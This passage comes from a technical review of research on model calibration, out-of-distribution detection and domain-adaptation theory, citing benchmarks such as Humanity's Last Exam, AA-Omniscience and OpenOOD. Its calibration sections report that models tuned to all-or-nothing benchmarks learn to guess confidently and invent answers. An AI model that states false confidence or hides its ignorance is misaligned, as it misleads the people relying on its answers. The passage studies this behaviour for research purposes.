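The huge datasets on which developers pretrain these models don't seem to explain their good calibration, though broad data explains much of CLIP's accuracy under shift. When Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining data for BiT, a convolutional family, from 1.3 million pictures to 300 million, accuracy rose, but the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with either amount. Model size doesn't explain the difference between families either. Within most families, larger models were slightly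 worse calibrated on ordinary pictures and better calibrated on badly damaged ones. The design of the network is therefore the most likely cause, but Minderer and colleagues could only speculate about which part of the design matters.

Neither study is a fully independent test of the method that did best in it, because Minderer had helped to invent the Vision Transformer and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, on Ovadia's team, had helped to develop ensembles for this purpose. The ECE is also noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 50% confidence, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 predictions, the gap shrinks to about 1.3 points. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate BiT models could look either better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones, depending on how many groups the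 predictions were divided into.

They also asked how much calibration matters to someone who can reject a model's doubtful answers. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate about 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model was the better choice unless the user rejected more than 70% of its answers. For this family, at least, improving accuracy was a better use of effort than improving calibration.

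### Language models before and after post-training

Pretraining seemed to improve calibration on text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that two early pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had up to 3.5 times less calibration error than simpler models on unfamiliar kinds of text.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied larger models at Anthropic. These were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which also worked fairly well. The third experiment was the closest to the 2016 question and had the weakest result. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before proposing one. The predictions carried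 over partly to new kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated there.

A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 suggested that reinforcement learning could undo good calibration. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but noticeably less so after this later training, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the chart and explained why the pretrained model should be calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If a model gives 90% to continuations that occur 70% of the time, its average penalty is about 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% reduces the penalty to 0.61, so training pushes the model towards 70%. (Guo's image classifiers had the same kind of loss and still became overconfident,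 probably because they were trained many times on the same small set of pictures.) Reinforcement learning has no such built-in pressure towards calibrated probabilities.

The newer evidence on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Pretrained models, even small ones, were well calibrated. In one family of models, training on example conversations left calibration fairly good, but further training on people's preferences between answers damaged it. Step-by-step reasoning before answering could also damage calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of every size were better calibrated than their pretrained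 versions, under three different methods of extracting confidence. The harm shown in the GPT-4 chart therefore does not occur in all post-trained models.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries.

Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training data. They proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Invented answers are still avoidable, because developers can later train a model to reply "I don't know".

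Most tests discourage a model from answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this all-or-nothing grading. A developer who tunes a model to score well on those benchmarks will end up with one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

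Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip.) At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want this rule inside the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

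### Current models on hard questions

One of the nine all-or-nothing benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. It ranks models by accuracy but also records each model's stated confidence. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the models tested at its launch were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80%. By December 2026 the leading model was right 54.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 39%. Most of this drop in calibration error does not necessarily reflect a better ability to judge when an answer is right.

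A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. If it answered more questions correctly, its calibration error would fall even though its confidence stayed the same. The last column of the table gives the calibration error of such a model for comparison. The named models' scores come from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's results from February 2026.

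| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Third place | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

From the bottom row to the top row, calibration error fell by 44 points, while the error that constant certainty would produce at the same accuracy fell by 49. Higher accuracy alone could therefore account for the whole drop. The second-place model's error is 34 points below what constant certainty would produce, whereas the third-place model, with almost the same accuracy, is barely better than constant certainty.

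These errors probably overstate how badly the models would do on ordinary questions. The organisers accepted questions only if several leading models of the time had failed them, which favours questions that models get confidently wrong. Some of the official answers may also be mistaken. The encyclopedia article cites a FutureHouse investigation suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's figures are also not comparable with the ECEs above, because its version of calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

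*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives a somewhat better picture. In July 2026, it tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and graded them by Brier score. Two models beat the human tester. Several others did worse than someone who guesses at random and reports the odds of a random guess. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better.

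The overconfidence was extreme on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and excluded 13 after an audit. The model's stated probability of success averaged 61.7% on the remaining 87, but it resolved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Resolving nine open conjectures is impressive, but a mathematician who used the model's confidence to decide which attempts to check would waste a lot of time.

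AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, already scores abstention much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67, on a revised set of questions that is harder for most models.

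Again, most of the gain seems to come from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 is right on 79% of the questions, so a score of 67 means it is wrong on about 12% and declined to answer or was only partly right on the other 9% or so. It gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already attributed the record score of an earlier version, Fable 5, to accuracy rather than fewer invented answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had slightly more knowledge than Fable 5 but guessed more often when it lacked the answer, and the two effects cancelled out.

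Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon guess far less, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they don't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. These rates should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

More reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. *ConfidenceBench* found that it generally improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on unanswerable questions, where the right response was to abstain. The models were worse at abstaining than at answering ordinary questions, and the gap was larger than in versions of the same models without reasoning training. They also reasoned for at least as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable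 ones. The two findings are compatible, since every multiple-choice question has an answer, and a model trained to keep looking for one may be slow to conclude that none exists.

### Whether a system can tell

Researchers measured every calibration error in this section by comparing the model's confidence with the correct labels, which the model did not have. If a speech recogniser's accuracy drops in a noisy café but its confidence stays at 90%, its confidence scores don't reveal the drop.

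An engineer with enough labelled examples from the new conditions can measure the gap and choose a new temperature. Without labels, the system needs some other source of evidence. Disagreement within an ensemble is one, and it often rises when the data shifts, but ten networks with the same blind spot will agree on the same mistake. Another is a second model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model's confidence to correct a larger post-trained one without labels, and cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. That is a large gain, and it makes practical use of the good calibration of pretrained models. But it depends on the small model staying calibrated on the new data, and checking that takes labels. (*Conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one confidence figure, has guarantees with assumptions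 of their own.)

None of these studies ran the speech test that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Ovadia and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as a reason to study shift, but they tested images, text, advertising records and DNA.

Research on reducing measured calibration error has *progressed* for image classifiers, although inventors of the winning methods took part in the main tests. Results for language models are uneven, and much of the apparent gain on the hardest questions comes from better knowledge. Researchers have mostly *reframed* the question of whether a system can detect that its confidence has become unreliable. They now measure a model's calibration error on a test with known answers, or check whether the model declines questions it would get wrong. A system that meets new conditions without labels still has no general way to detect that, for example, the predictions it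 makes with 90% confidence are now correct only 60% of the time.

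## Comparisons of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model with unreliable confidence is less dangerous if something flags the inputs it can't handle. In the September 2016 call, Steinhardt asked whether a system could identify "strange" inputs and act conservatively. Hendrycks and Gimpel posted their paper a few weeks later, and most later work uses its test format. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

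*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already tried rejecting pictures whose top probability was low. This helped somewhat but did not stop "fooling images", artificial patterns that a network confidently labels as objects.

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector flags an input if the classifier's confidence in its top answer, the *maximum softmax score*, is below a threshold. (Softmax is the name of the calculation that turns raw scores into probabilities.)

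Researchers tested the detector on a classifier trained on one dataset. They mixed the classifier's test pictures with pictures from another dataset and checked how well the detector's score separated the two. This test needs no extra labeling, because a picture counts as unfamiliar if it came from the other dataset.

The main measure in these comparisons is AUROC, the share of all pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input in which the familiar input gets the higher score. Suppose a classifier's top probabilities are 99%, 90% and 60% for three familiar pictures, and 80% and 50% for two unfamiliar ones. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

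The baseline did better when the two datasets were very different than when they were similar. It separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, but a model that sorted messages from 15 newsgroups scored 75% at spotting messages from five others. A model that labelled parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* scored 80% at spotting words from tweets and only 61% at spotting words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested a rough scale on which anything above 90% is excellent and anything below 60% is a failure.

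The same score also separated a classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This is useful, but it means a low score can come from either an unfamiliar image or a familiar one that is hard to classify, and the detector can't distinguish between the two.

### Three successors

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which adds two steps to the baseline. It divides the raw scores by a temperature, as in temperature scaling. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, the reverse of the fast gradient sign method. This change tends to raise the score of familiar pictures more than that of strange ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the share of strange pictures wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% with the baseline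 to 4.3% with ODIN.

The *Mahalanobis* method, from 2018, ignores the probabilities and looks at the network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the raw scores. An engineer computes the average feature vector *μ*ₖ for each category *k*, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The strangeness of an input with features *z* is its distance to the nearest category:

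min over *k* of (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)

The Σ⁻¹ term adjusts the distance for the features' usual variation. If two features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 10 adds only 1 to the distance in a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but 100 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the raw scores. Their *energy score* is

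*E*(*x*) = −log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*))

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the raw score for answer *i*, and Σ here is an ordinary sum. (The full formula also has a temperature, which is 1 here.) Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector flags inputs whose energy is above a threshold.

If one picture gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 and another gets 12, 11 and 10, softmax gives both a top probability of about 0.67, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Their energies are about −2.4 and −12.4, which reflects that the second picture matched all three categories much more strongly, information that softmax discards. In a real case, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number got top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

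With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the energy score reduced the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images. Both measures are legitimate, but the improvement would have seemed much smaller in a paper that led with AUROC.

### Why modelling the data failed

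All these methods start from a classifier, which learns to tell its categories apart but not what pictures in general look like. It seems more natural to train a *generative* model, which estimates the probability density of any picture, and flag pictures with low density. Researchers have suggested this since at least 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether density can identify unfamiliar inputs. They used Glow, a generative model whose densities are easy to compute exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, then measured the density it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 colour values in a picture, the difference is about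 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

The same problem occurred with other datasets and with two other kinds of generative model. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher density to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrities' faces gave higher density to house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher density to CIFAR-10.

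Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how widely the pixel values in each dataset are spread. Suppose, for example, that a model treats each of an image's 3,072 values as an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The picture with the highest density is a uniform grey, with 0 everywhere. But the model would practically never generate that picture, because nearly all its samples lie about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the centre. Pictures with little contrast get a higher density than the model's typical samples, and the pixel values in house-number images vary less than those in CIFAR-10 photographs.

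Even a perfect model of the familiar data would not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and achieves an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred on −100 rates larger values as less familiar and achieves 92%, because the unfamiliar values happen to be larger.

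A detector needs the ratio of an input's density among strange data to its density among familiar data, but a model of the familiar data gives only the second density. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as a principled method and not just a patch. However, someone has to choose a stand-in for the strange data, and the detector may fail on inputs that don't resemble the stand-in.

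### Comparisons under equal conditions

By 2021, many methods had outperformed earlier ones in tests run by their inventors. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared the baseline, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets, using the same network and training procedure throughout.

The methods were not equally good, though none won on every pair. With the full training data, ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat the baseline on 14 of the 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. With a tenth of the data, Mahalanobis won on only three, probably because the matrix Σ takes a lot of data to estimate.

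Tajwar and colleagues also built two small artificial datasets to show why the ranking of methods can change. In one, the unfamiliar points lie far from all the training data and from the boundary between the two categories. The classifier is more confident about them than about familiar points, so the baseline's AUROC is 0%, while a distance-based method gets 100%. In the other, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray familiar points. The baseline gets 100% on this dataset, and the distance-based method gets 32.5%. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that the problem was too broad and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which a method works reliably.

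*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) implemented more than 30 methods in one codebase so that others could compare them fairly. A serious flaw in the first version was that some methods could train on images from the same categories that the test later treated as unfamiliar, which turned detection into ordinary classification. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) fixed this, extended the comparison to 40 methods, and chose each method's settings on data separate from the test data. Settings for earlier methods, including ODIN and Mahalanobis, had originally been chosen using the test data. The new version also dropped two popular sets of unfamiliar images because visible artefacts made them too easy to detect.

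The table shows AUROC for some of the methods. "Similar" means unfamiliar pictures that are hard to tell from familiar ones, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier. "Different" covers sets such as handwritten digits and textures. The nearest-neighbour method measures distance to individual training pictures in feature space. ASH deletes most of a late layer's activations before computing a score. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all answers on some unfamiliar pictures.

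| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2016 baseline) | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
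| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

Two of the three successors described above did worse than the 2016 baseline on CIFAR-10, and none beat it on similar ImageNet pictures. Of the three, ASH did best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure did best on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues found that it helps mainly when the unfamiliar pictures used in training resemble those in the test.

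On ImageNet, detection improved much more for pictures clearly different from the training data than for similar ones. From the baseline to ASH, the AUROC for clearly different pictures rose from 85.2% to 95.7%, so the detector ranked about 4% of pairs wrongly instead of 15%. For similar pictures, the AUROC rose by only two points. The best combination Zhang and colleagues found for similar pictures, ASH on a network trained with more varied versions of its pictures, reached 82.2%.

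The split between "similar" and "different" datasets is inconsistent. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar datasets by how hard they were to detect, so the similar ones were bound to get lower scores. For CIFAR they sorted by content, and on CIFAR-100 the baseline did slightly better on similar pictures than on different ones. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because team member Yixuan Li had helped to invent ODIN, the energy score and the nearest-neighbour method, but the results show no sign of favouritism.

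Zhang and colleagues made the test more realistic by adding damaged pictures, drawings and the ImageNetV2 photographs to the familiar inputs, since a detector for new kinds of object shouldn't flag a dog just because the photograph is blurred. The baseline's AUROC on similar categories fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. The methods were responding partly to changes in style or picture quality, which a good classifier ought to ignore.

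Large pretrained models helped to some extent. Zero-shot CLIP was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at detecting clearly different pictures, but had mixed results on similar ones. DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabeled pictures, improved detection in every case after Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to its features.

Small technical choices still matter a great deal. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, ICML 2025) ranks Mahalanobis methods among the most effective for ImageNet, even though the version in the table did barely better than guessing on similar pictures. The paper finds that performance varies a lot between networks because the length of the feature vectors varies, and that rescaling every vector to the same length largely fixes this.

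### Missing features and the wrong question

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on raw scores work mostly by responding to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained to recognize dogs and boats has features that respond to fur, ears and hulls. A sofa triggers few of these, so all its raw scores are low. The detector can therefore flag the sofa even if the network has no features specific to sofas.

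In one experiment, six CIFAR-10 categories were known and the other four were new. Pictures of known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures of new objects.

They then tested which features were responsible. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others, such as cats and sofas. To find the features that respond to objects, they blurred the object but not the background in pictures of the known kinds and checked which features became less active. They then calculated how much each type of feature lowered the top raw score for new objects, compared with its average for known objects. In the picture with the lowest top score, weak responses from features that normally detect the object and count in its favour lowered the score by 6.2, while all the other types of feature together lowered it by 1.3. Across 857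 pictures of new objects, these weak responses accounted for nearly all the variation in how strange a picture seemed.

If the hypothesis is right, such detectors will miss new objects that have many familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. The hypothesis would also explain why new categories that resemble known ones have been so much harder to detect.

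Li and colleagues (ICML 2025) go further, arguing that a classifier trained only on familiar categories is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, regardless of the score used. Scores based on probabilities measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

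In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis method separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing.

Detection methods also often flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Some ImageNet pictures contain several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. A classifier's uncertainty is rightly high for these pictures, and methods based on that uncertainty separated them from pictures of new categories with an AUROC of only about 60%.

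To find out how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with features from their largest pretrained model, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on categories similar to ImageNet's. Real detectors did worse, largely because many features are irrelevant to the task and nobody can tell which ones without examples of the unfamiliar data. Choosing the best features for each unfamiliar dataset improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten points on average, but features chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

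Several popular methods don't solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" category to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on damaged or altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%, because it had trained the network to be unsure about anything unusual. Methods that measure disagreement among plausible models, such as ensembles, can get worse at detection when given more training data of the familiar kind, because the models then agree more closely on all inputs, including strange ones.

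Li and colleagues convincingly explain why these detectors fail, but an indirect measure can still be useful, as an AUROC of 95.7% on clearly different pictures shows. Some of the failures they report may also be harmless. For example, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 95% of examples from a second dataset for the same task, but those examples don't need flagging if the model answers them correctly. Li and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend that developers first decide whether a model should cope with a change or report it.

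No direct rebuttal of Li and colleagues' criticism seems to have appeared. Müller and Hein's rescaling improves one of the criticised methods, but the method still can't use features that the network never learned. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such methods must assume something about what the other distributions look like, and there is a theorem about when such detection is learnable at all.

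### Unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet

A picture of a mountain is clearly outside the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It is hard to say what would count as unfamiliar for a language model trained on much of the internet, because its training data includes text about mountains, tax law and most other things its users mention.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a language model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds mistakes to a chosen share of the words. This ensures that the altered data is unfamiliar to the model and controls how unfamiliar it is, but the method works only because the model is tiny by current standards. For larger models, the paper treats jailbreak prompts and changes of language style as kinds of out-of-distribution input.

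Other recent work measures different things under the same name:

- *OODBench* (2026) has 40,000 examples of unusual objects from *common* categories, and tests whether models that take both pictures and text still answer correctly. They lose a good deal of accuracy. This is a test of accuracy under shift, not of detection.
- *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar datasets, and calibration error on the latter, alongside AUROC for detection.
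- Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, uses OOD detection as a guardrail for chatbots. The method examines a prompt together with the model's response, because a dangerous prompt can look harmless by itself.

Of these methods, the guardrail is furthest from the 2016 question of how to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it is meant to detect harmful ones. A developer may want it to block a request for help with a poison even if the request closely resembles text in the training data, and to allow a harmless question about an obscure dialect even if nothing similar appears there.

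*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, extends the definition of shift for language models to include changes in the conversation's format, the user's goals and the rule for scoring answers. A model might have learned everything it needs for a task and still fail because what counts as a good answer has changed. On this view, no single test can certify a model, so developers have to keep monitoring it in use.

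Detection has therefore *progressed* for image classifiers given images clearly unlike their training data. It has nearly *stalled* for images from categories similar to the training ones, where more than a hundred papers over seven years produced a gain of about six points on ImageNet. For general-purpose models, researchers have *reframed* the problem as one of harmful prompts, unusual examples or "I don't know" answers.

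### Acting on a flag

The large comparisons hardly cover what a system should do after it detects an unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often assume the classifier will decline to answer. That works for a photo application, and a hospital can send an unfamiliar scan to a specialist. But a self-driving car at full speed must keep steering, and stopping suddenly may be more dangerous than carrying on.

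A good AUROC is not enough to decide when a detector should flag an input. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones, which is better than most of the methods above. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than one flag in 50 will be right, and a person who has to check them all will soon stop taking them seriously. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other.

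Ma, Zou and Liu, in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly criticize researchers for concentrating on scores and overlooking the rules for turning scores into decisions. Their rule handles inputs as they arrive and limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. This would solve the problem of the overwhelmed checker, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs are missed. If the underlying score is poor, the rule can stay within its limit only by flagging very few inputs.

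The right threshold also depends on costs. If a human check costs £1 and an unchecked mistake costs £100, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If the mistake costs £2, the chance would have to be above 50%. A detector that only ranks inputs from familiar to strange can't give that probability. A system with several possible responses, such as slowing down, asking for help or stopping, would need an estimate of how likely each one is to go wrong. Work on detection has mostly *neglected* this part of the 2016 question.

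## Mathematical results on what can be guaranteed

A proof can sometimes show that no detector will catch every strange input, which experiments can't do. A problem is *impossible as posed* if two situations produce exactly the same data but need different answers. More data of the same kind or faster computers won't help. Solving the problem takes a different kind of data, such as labels, or an added assumption. The 2016 lists contain both problems like this and problems that are merely hard, which can be solved but take a lot of data, computation or ingenuity.

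### A bound with a term that nobody can observe

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody new. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier *h* in a chosen family satisfies

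*ε*_new(*h*) ≤ *ε*_old(*h*) + ½*d* + 4√[(2*V* log(2*m*) + log(2/*δ*)) / *m*] + *λ*

Here *ε*_old and *ε*_new are the error rates on the old and new data. The term ½*d* is the largest change, from the old inputs to the new ones, in how often two classifiers from the family disagree. An engineer can estimate it from unlabelled messages. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating it from only *m* unlabelled messages from each source. In that term, *V* is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, a measure of its flexibility. *λ* is the lowest total of old and new error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

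Nobody can calculate *λ* without labels from the new data. Suppose a new user gets the same mix of messages as the old users but wants exactly the ones they called spam, and no others. The inputs haven't changed, so *d* is 0. A filter that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time, and because every filter's two error rates add up to 100%, *λ* is 100%. Every observable term would be the same for a new user who agreed with the old ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that measuring *λ* usually takes some labelled data from the new source. Ben-David and colleagues expect *λ* to be small in the cases that matter, an assumption that is reasonable for spam.

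The observable terms aren't much use for a large network either. With *V* = 10, a million unlabelled messages from each source and *δ* = 5%, the square-root term adds about 7 percentage points. If *V* is a million, it adds more than 2,000 points, so the bound allows any error rate. The theorem is more useful for explaining when a model can transfer to new data than for predicting its error.

### Why reweighting runs out of examples

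The covariate shift assumption is that the distribution of inputs may change but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. This rules out a new user who disagrees with the training labels about what counts as spam. Under this assumption, reweighting the old examples to match the new distribution works in principle, but it can require an impractically large number of examples.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, worked out the cost in a simple case. Suppose each input is one number. The old inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the new ones a bell curve centred on *m*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The weight for an old example *x* is the ratio of the two densities, which is exp(*mx* − *m*²/2). Averaged over the old data, the weight is 1 and the squared weight is exp(*m*²).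 The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of ordinary examples that *n* weighted ones are worth, is about

*n* × (mean weight)² / (mean squared weight) = *n* × exp(−*m*²)

At *m* = 1, a million examples are worth about 368,000. At *m* = 3, the mean squared weight is exp(9), or about 8,100, so the million examples are worth about 120. At *m* = 4, they are worth less than one. The loss is so large because, when *m* = 3, half of the new inputs are above 3 but only about 1,350 of the million old ones are, and a few of those get very large weights.

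Extra features make this worse. If each of ten independent features shifts by one standard deviation, a million examples have an effective sample size of about 45. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend discarding irrelevant features before reweighting. They tested this on ten datasets, adding pure-noise features to most of them. Selecting features first often worked much better than reweighting with all of them, even when the latter used the exact weights. This suggests that the main problem was the small effective sample size, not errors in estimating the weights. But discarding features is also risky, because the relation between the remaining features and the answer may no longer stay fixed.

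Another remedy is to cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) still uses the mean squared weight to control this problem. Reweighting is therefore difficult but possible when covariate shift holds, though checking whether it holds requires new labels.

### Estimating error without labels

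In 2016 some researchers hoped to avoid covariate shift altogether. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) proved a theorem based on the idea of comparing three independent parts of an input.

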